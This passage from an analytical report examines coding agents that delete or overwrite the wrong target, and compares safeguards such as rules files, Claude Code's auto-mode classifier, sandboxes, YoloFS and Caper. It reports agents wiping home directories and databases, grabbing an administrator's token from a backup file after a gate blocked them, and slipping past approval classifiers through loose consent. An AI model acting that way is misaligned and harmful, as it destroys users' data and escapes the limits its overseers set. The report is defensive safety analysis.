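According to Lim and Neo, Anthropic and OpenAI found these cases by running automatic monitors over large amounts of their own internal traffic. This method may be more useful than the cases themselves, because a company that can search its traffic for bad actions can also count the harmless ones. Outsiders can't do this, and nobody runs such a monitor for many of the models whose weights anyone can download.

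### Why the reports don't give a rate

The public reports are not enough to calculate an accident rate, because they are a poor guide to the number of accidents and contain nothing about the number of occasions on which one could have happened.

People are more likely to report a lost drive than a lost temporary folder, and less likely still to report a near miss. The survey includes one near miss, in which a user asked Copilot to move a file, Copilot proposed deleting the whole folder, and the approval prompt stopped it. Users must have declined many more such prompts and then forgotten them. Users also can't report harm they never notice. In the survey, 83 percent of users with a known reaction noticed the harm immediately, but that figure is based on reports from people who noticed enough to complain and from researchers who found harm on others' behalf.

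Products with many users and a public place for complaints will look worse than they are. Claude Code has 97 reports and Cursor has 37, but this doesn't show that Claude Code is more dangerous, because nobody has adjusted the counts for how much each product is used. About 71 percent of the reports come from public GitHub pages, where companies rarely describe accidents on their private systems. The December 2025 outage at Amazon became public only because employees spoke to a newspaper.

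Many reports also rest on one user's word. A user may blame the agent for something another program did, as happened with the repeated hard resets in Claude Code issue 40710. The developer's post about 48,218 deleted files has disappeared. Such reports can still be true, and several contain commands that anyone can check, but a count gives well-documented and doubtful reports equal weight.

The survey's entries vary in what they count. One covers a forum thread about Codex in which at least eight other users described the same kind of loss. Five others, with issue numbers between 14016 and 14021, concern Copilot erasing code and may all stem from one faulty release. Zhong and colleagues excluded duplicates, but two entries appear to describe the same Antigravity user who lost a D: drive.

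The collection can't show a trend either. GitHub numbers a project's issues roughly in the order people file them. Of the survey's 85 reports from Claude Code's GitHub page, 30 have numbers between 34,095 and 35,183. That range covers about 3 percent of the numbers up to that point but contains 35 percent of the reports. These failures may have been more frequent for a few weeks, but it's more likely that the search found recent issues more easily than old ones.

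The survey covers files but not databases or cloud services, and it ends in March 2026. For both reasons, it leaves out losses like PocketOS's. It also does not count deletions that the user requested, so it can miss cases where a requested deletion hit the wrong target, as the Mergify case showed.

We can infer little from the number of public reports about how often these accidents happen. Suppose 20 public reports describe an agent acting on the wrong branch, directory or database. The table shows the accident rate under two invented figures for the number of sessions and two invented figures for the share of accidents that people report.

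| | 1 accident in 10 reported | 1 accident in 1,000 reported |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million sessions | 1 in 50,000 sessions | 1 in 500 sessions |
| 1 billion sessions | 1 in 5 million sessions | 1 in 50,000 sessions |

The highest rate is 10,000 times the lowest, and the same 20 reports are consistent with both. A programmer who starts several sessions a day could expect an accident within a year at the highest rate, while most programmers would never have one at the lowest.

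### The thin record for 2024

The survey nominally starts in February 2024 but contains little from that year. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the current Codex, which all came out in 2025, account for 190 of the 290 reports, so at most 100 could date from 2024. The source list gives no dates, and only one of its web addresses includes the year 2024. That page demonstrates how instructions hidden in source code made Copilot leak a user's chat, which isn't a case of an agent acting on the wrong target.

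In the best-documented accident of 2024, the upgrade of Shlegeris's desktop, the agent was working on the right machine. This case doesn't show how often agents confused one object with another that year. Far fewer people then let a language model run commands unattended, and those who did often used small programs of their own, as Shlegeris did, so there was usually no product forum where they could complain.

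### Data that would give a rate

Some recordings of ordinary sessions are already public. Lim and Neo took theirs from SWE-Chat, which contains the conversations, commands and code changes from 5,851 real sessions in 205 public GitHub repositories. A researcher could review every delete, reset and overwrite in it and judge whether the agent had the right target.

This would be worth doing, but it could detect only fairly common accidents. If the 5,851 sessions contained no wrong deletion, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,950, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of sessions to get a limit with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 sessions without an accident. The sessions also come from people who work in public and agreed to share them, so probably few involve live customer databases.

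Companies that run coding agents could better estimate how often this happens from their own records. For every command that deletes or overwrites something, they would need the full path or identifier of the object that changed, not only the text of the command. They would also need to know what the user meant, which logs don't directly record. A company could ask a random sample of users shortly after a deletion, or look for signs of trouble, such as a user restoring a deleted file a minute later. Approval prompts that users declined would provide data on near misses.

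Studies should report results per destructive command as well as per session, because a user about to ask for a deletion would want to know how often deletions go wrong. Suppose two agents each delete one wrong folder in 10,000 sessions, but the first makes 20,000 deletions in those sessions and the second makes only 100. Their error rates per session are the same, but the first gets one deletion in 20,000 wrong and the second gets one in 100 wrong.

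Companies could count these mistakes, since Anthropic has already published the share of permission prompts that users accept. They may be reluctant to publish their accidents, and they have to protect their customers' privacy, but publishing the number of mistaken deletions alongside the number of all deletions wouldn't reveal anyone's files.

Laboratory tests could supply the other part of the answer. Researchers could set up Ana's two `build` folders in a real harness, leave the shell in the wrong one, ask for a deletion a thousand times and count how often the agent deletes the wrong folder. "Delete Irrelevant File" already does something like this for the choice of a file, though not for the shell. Such a test measures how often agents make the mistake in a confusing situation, so researchers would still need data from real sessions to learn how often that situation arises. If it arose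 in one session in 200, and agents then chose wrongly one time in 50, there would be one accident in 10,000 sessions. At present, nobody outside the companies can supply the real figure for either rate.

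## Which safeguards stop an action on the wrong target?

An agent acting on the wrong target usually thinks it is deleting the right folder or clearing the test database, so it has no reason to hesitate. A safeguard against this error has to work despite that belief, and many common safeguards don't.

### Written rules

Users can give an agent standing rules in a text file that the harness adds to its context, such as `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code. But a rule like "do not touch production" doesn't help if the agent mistakes production for staging.

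A rule works better if it requires an action instead of a judgement. Ana could write "before deleting a table, print the database's host, and stop unless it is `db.staging.example`". This rule applies whichever database the agent thinks it is using. But the agent still has to follow it, and similar rules had mixed results in the SWE-MISBEHAVIOR tests.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares rules files with an enforced gate, a program that refuses certain requests. With a neutral file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. When a gate was in place, it denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. Crossings were so rare that the results were inconclusive on every question the study tested, so they provide little evidence about how much a rules file helps.

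One of its runs does show that a gate can block a request whatever the agent believes about the address. An agent running DeepSeek sent a request to `/admin/calendar/purge`, which it described as the way to clear a lock. The gate blocked it seven times, whichever credential the agent used, including an administrator's token from a backup file.

### Checks before a command

A check helps a mistaken agent only if it brings in a fact from outside the agent's own beliefs and stops the command when that fact is wrong. For the working directory, a single line can do both:

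`test "$(pwd)" = /home/ana/shop/web && rm -rf build`

Here the shell deletes `build` only if its current directory is `web`. An absolute path is a simpler protection against the same error. Neither helps if the agent has misunderstood which folder Ana meant, because it would use the wrong folder in the check or the path.

For a database, the agent has to choose carefully which fact to check. In the earlier `DROP TABLE` example, both addresses end in `/shop`, so the database's name is `shop` in both staging and production. The `psql` command `\conninfo` also prints the host, which differs. A company could also store a label in each database and have its scripts refuse to drop a table unless the label is "staging". If it refreshes staging from a production snapshot, as GitLab did, the "production" label is copied too, and the scripts refuse to drop tables in staging until someone corrects it,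 which is inconvenient but safe.

Prisma 8 records each database's schema version in the database itself, and each migration specifies the version it starts from. If the two differ, the migration stops before it changes anything. If staging and production are at the same version, as they often are just after a release, a migration meant for one will also run on the other. Madden's claim that the check catches a wrong `.env` file or connection string every time therefore seems too strong.

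Listing the matched objects before a deletion helps when something on the list would surprise the reader. In the junction case, a trial run of the script would have listed 55,550 files. Every path would probably have begun with the test copy's folder, because a program that walks through a junction builds each path from the folder where it started. Only the number of files would have looked wrong, and only to someone who knew the copy held 7,332. If the agent has chosen the wrong one of two similar folders, even the number may look right.

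The agent should then delete only the items on the list, without running its search pattern again. A second search may match something new, such as a branch that Ben has since pushed.

### Do agents ask the user?

An agent can catch any wrong target by asking the user, who knows which one she meant. But agents tend to ask when they are unsure, so an agent that is confident about the wrong target is unlikely to ask.

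*DelegationBench* (2026) treats asking for permission as separate from asking for information, since an agent can know every fact and still lack permission. An agent that asks only when it lacks information won't ask before deleting `api/build` if it is sure it has the right folder. If it must get permission for every deletion, it will still ask "Delete `/home/ana/shop/api/build`?", and the full path gives Ana a chance to notice the mistake.

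Tests suggest that agents ask for clarification too rarely when information is missing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave coding agents harmless but incomplete instructions for operating software systems and measured whether they acted on the wrong target or went beyond the intended scope. Such violations occurred consistently across the agents and models tested.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), agents passed 75 to 89 percent of tasks when they had all the information. When the benchmark withheld some of it and agents had to decide whether to ask, they passed 4 to 24 percent. Most of the leading models never asked and delivered something plausible but wrong. Training may partly explain this, since a fairly small model improved after its developers rewarded necessary questions and penalised unnecessary ones.

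Agents built on newer models ask users questions somewhat more often. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, rather than coding agents. On information-finding tasks, the category in which users left out the most requirements, agents using GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0 percent of cases and those using Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8 percent. The rate for every other model was at most 5 percent. Of 609 questions across all the models, only 24 percent concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53 percent concerned one the user had already stated.

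*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* found that Claude Code asked a person something in 11 of 180 steps. The 180 steps weren't designed to be ambiguous, so the low number isn't necessarily a fault.

More questions would help only if users read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, up from the 93 percent Anthropic gave earlier, but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. The difference suggests that one question about a full list of targets would get more attention than thirty separate prompts, though users may simply dislike many of the plans.

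### How auto mode reviews a command

In Claude Code's auto mode, the automatic reviewer described earlier, which Anthropic calls the *classifier*, approves actions. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan have started in this mode by default since version 2.1.283.

Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without going through the classifier. Edits to files inside the project also skip the classifier, since the user can review them with version control. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Auto mode suspends users' broadest permission rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let dangerous commands skip this check.

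The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It works in two stages:

1. It gives a one-word verdict, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it finds no problem, the action goes ahead.
2. If it flags the action, it reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed.

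Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real overeager actions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage makes auto mode bearable by cutting blocked actions from about 850 in 10,000 to about 40. But it also approves some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. Those cases also leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 52 involved a wrong target.

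Given the 17 percent, Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for someone who had switched off all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully.

### Loose consent and missing results

Most of the misses Anthropic examined were the mistakes about consent described in the Mergify case. The classifier finds something in the conversation that resembles approval but doesn't check whether it covers everything the command would affect.

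The classifier can nearly always find something that resembles approval, because an overeager agent is usually working on a real request. Gaubert's "Yeah go ahead" is one example. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

To check what an approval covers, the classifier would also have to identify what the command will change, and it often can't do that without the results of earlier commands. The table applies Anthropic's description of the classifier to four examples from earlier sections.

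| Command | What the classifier can tell | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` | The command includes the home directory | Why the agent added it |
| `rm -rf build`, after `cd api` | The agent tried to enter `api` | Whether the `cd` worked |
| `psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "DROP TABLE orders"` | The command deletes a table called `orders` | Which database it is in |
| A Python script that the agent wrote to delete a test copy | The text of the script | Whether the test copy contains junctions |

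Auto mode therefore has a good chance of stopping the first command. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes the default rules from the March launch, which treat any move from the project into `~/` as going beyond the task. In the other three cases, the classifier may be unable to distinguish a correct command from a disastrous one.

Checking the target in a separate call doesn't solve this either. If an agent runs `\conninfo` in one call and drops the table in the next, the classifier receives the `\conninfo` command but not its output. A condition inside the command, like `test "$(pwd)" = ...`, is more useful because the classifier receives it along with the action.

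Anthropic has made at least one exception to withholding results from the classifier. By August 2026, the classifier received the repository's Git status before a command like `git reset --hard`. In the case of the lost Pulumi work, the status would have shown the uncommitted changes, but not whose they were.

### The June 2026 rule about stacks

In Claude Code version 2.1.183, auto mode began blocking `terraform destroy` and the equivalent Pulumi and AWS CDK commands unless the user asked for the specific stack, according to the release notes copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.183*. A *stack* is a named group of cloud resources that a tool like Terraform manages together. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.182 to v2.1.183 Major Updates* (2026) reported the change on 19 June.

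The same version blocks Git commands that discard local work, such as `git reset --hard` and `git stash drop`, unless the user asked for that. It also stops the agent from amending commits it didn't make in the current session.

This rule addresses vague consent by requiring consent to name the target. It would probably have blocked the command at DataTalks.Club, where Grigorev had agreed to a deletion through Terraform but had only asked to remove duplicates.

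But the rule compares the user's words with the command, and the state file determines what Terraform deletes. Suppose Grigorev had asked the agent to destroy the stack for his new website, and the agent had run `terraform destroy` with the old state file in place. He would have named a stack and given permission, but the command would still have deleted the course platform. The rule can't catch this unless the classifier also receives the list of resources in the state file.

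### Auto mode compared with human approval

Even an imperfect classifier may be safer than a tired user. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

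The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. More importantly, these commands were clearly dangerous, while a command with the wrong target often looks like ordinary work. The 89 percent figure may not apply to that kind of command.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database.

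These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode or the number it graded. If, hypothetically, the monitoring flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall (0.072 percent of sessions against 0.063 percent).

Users also chose their own mode, and some may prefer manual approval when they work on production systems, where a mistake does more harm. The grading also counts every kind of unrequested harm, so it can't show whether auto mode reduces wrong-target actions. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production.

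### Limits on what the agent can reach

Unlike the safeguards so far, limits on the agent's access don't involve a judgement by the agent, the user or a classifier. If the agent's account can't delete the production database, an attempt to delete it will fail even when the agent thinks it is using a different database.

A company can give the agent separate credentials that work only in staging. In July 2026, Bruno Lemos's tests emptied a live database because the project's test address pointed to it. If the login on his computer had worked only on a test database, the live database would have rejected the connection and the tests would have failed.

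This protection works only if the agent can't get hold of other credentials. The agent at PocketOS found its token in an unrelated file, and the DeepSeek agent that the gate refused had taken an administrator's token from a backup file. A production password therefore has to be stored where the agent can't read it, and leaving it out of the agent's instructions isn't enough. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process that holds production credentials from opening its own connection. He adds that many programmers give agents these credentials anyway because it is convenient.

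Some cloud services offer deletion protection, which blocks the deletion of a resource until someone switches off a separate setting. At DataTalks.Club, this would have kept the database whichever state file Terraform was using, though Terraform might still have deleted the network and load balancers. Deletion protection doesn't block commands that delete data inside the database, so it wouldn't have stopped the `TRUNCATE` command in Lemos's case. An agent whose account has permission to change the setting could also switch it off, much as agents add `--accept-data-loss` after seeing it suggested in an error message. Ideally, only a different account can remove the protection.

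A sandbox that allows changes only inside the project would have saved most of the data on LovesWorkin's Mac. The command would still have deleted the three project folders, but the sandbox would have blocked it from deleting the home directory. Willison trusts sandboxes more than auto mode because their limits are fixed, while a model's verdict can vary.

A sandbox doesn't protect the project directory, because the agent has to be able to change files there. It wouldn't have stopped an agent from deleting `api/build` instead of `web/build`. Users can also allow a command to run outside the sandbox. When Zhong and colleagues gave Codex tasks with hidden destructive effects, the sandbox blocked some commands and Codex asked to rerun them outside it. The approval prompt showed the command but not what it would delete.

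On 30 October 2026, Anthropic added a narrower limit to Claude Code, a setting that, when on, makes the agent's file-editing tools refuse any path outside the working directories, whatever the permission mode. It covers only those tools, so a user who wants the same limit on `rm` still needs a sandbox.

*Backups held elsewhere.* A backup doesn't prevent the error, but it works even if the agent and the user were both wrong about the target, provided that the agent's account can't delete it. In the junction case, a copy of the repository on a remote server would have preserved the committed files and their history. The user whose D: drive Antigravity erased recovered most of his files from a backup on another drive. A backup can't restore changes made after it was taken, and a company has to test it, as GitLab's failed backups showed.

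### YoloFS

A user could also let the agent work freely and decide afterwards which changes to keep. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, an experimental Linux filesystem, for this purpose. When an agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change in a separate area and leaves the real file unchanged. The agent sees the changed version, so it can keep working.

After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files the command created, modified or deleted, and saves a snapshot. If the agent notices a mistake, it can go back to an earlier snapshot. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS also asks the user before a command opens certain files, by default those in the home directory.

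Suppose Ana's agent tries to run `rm -rf build` in `api` while it thinks it is in `web`. A preview of the deletions will list files under `api/build`, which the agent doesn't expect, so it has a good chance of noticing the mistake. If the agent chose `api/build` because it misunderstood Ana, the list will match what it expected. Only Ana can catch that error, but she can do so before the files are deleted.

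Zhong and colleagues tested something similar with 11 small projects of 10 to 41 lines of code. In each, they asked Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, to run a routine command that also did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8.

In the remaining three, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One command copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for a normal part of the process. The other two overwrote configuration files, and the agent considered the new contents reasonable. YoloFS kept all three sets of changes out of the real files, so a user could still have rejected them. The test doesn't show how often real users would.

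YoloFS also required fewer user decisions than ordinary prompts. On 112 simple file tasks, users made 0.4 decisions per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 with Claude Code alone. The success rates were almost the same (99 and 98 percent).

YoloFS can hold back only changes to files. It can't hold back changes to databases on a server or to remote branches, because those changes leave the computer as soon as the agent sends the command. At DataTalks.Club, it could have shown that the agent had replaced the state file, but it couldn't have restored the platform that `terraform destroy` deleted.

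### Running a command before approving it

The agent in the three uncorrected tasks had to judge its own work. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give that job to a separate model. Their example is `make clean`, which runs whatever clean-up steps a project has defined. It deletes only `build` in one project but the source code and Git history in another, so a reviewer who reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

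The Caper system takes a snapshot of an isolated copy of the project and runs the agent's command there. It then gives a short report of the effects to a second model, which compares them with the user's request. Caper keeps the result if the second model approves; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with other safeguards on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Every system in the table used the model GLM-5.3-Flash as its agent.

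| Safeguard | Tasks that ended in harm | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 17.6% |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| YoloFS | 35.3% | 22.5% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 60.8% |

Caper also blocked only 1 percent of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Without the report of effects, the same reviewing model blocked 61.8 percent of them, so the report reduced false alarms.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to two of the systems. Auto mode's classifier ran on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's own. The YoloFS figure depends on whether the agent reversed the damage, which it tried to do in 66 of the 102 tasks, and doesn't seem to include the final review by a user. The tasks also hide the harm inside a tool, which favours a system that looks at effects. Hidden harm is not quite the same as a wrong target, but in both cases the command affects something the agent didn't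 expect.

Caper can undo only what happens inside its isolated copy, so Wu and colleagues switched off the network during their tests. A `DROP TABLE` command could then not reach a remote database, and the reviewer would not learn what it would have deleted. If the network were on, the command would delete the table before the reviewer read the report.

Trying such a command safely also requires copying the database. Madden describes a planned Prisma service that would copy the production database, apply a structural change to the copy and report the result. The service could also back up the production database and make the real change itself, so neither the agent nor the programmer would need permission to alter production. In July 2026 it was still in preparation, and only for databases that Prisma hosts.
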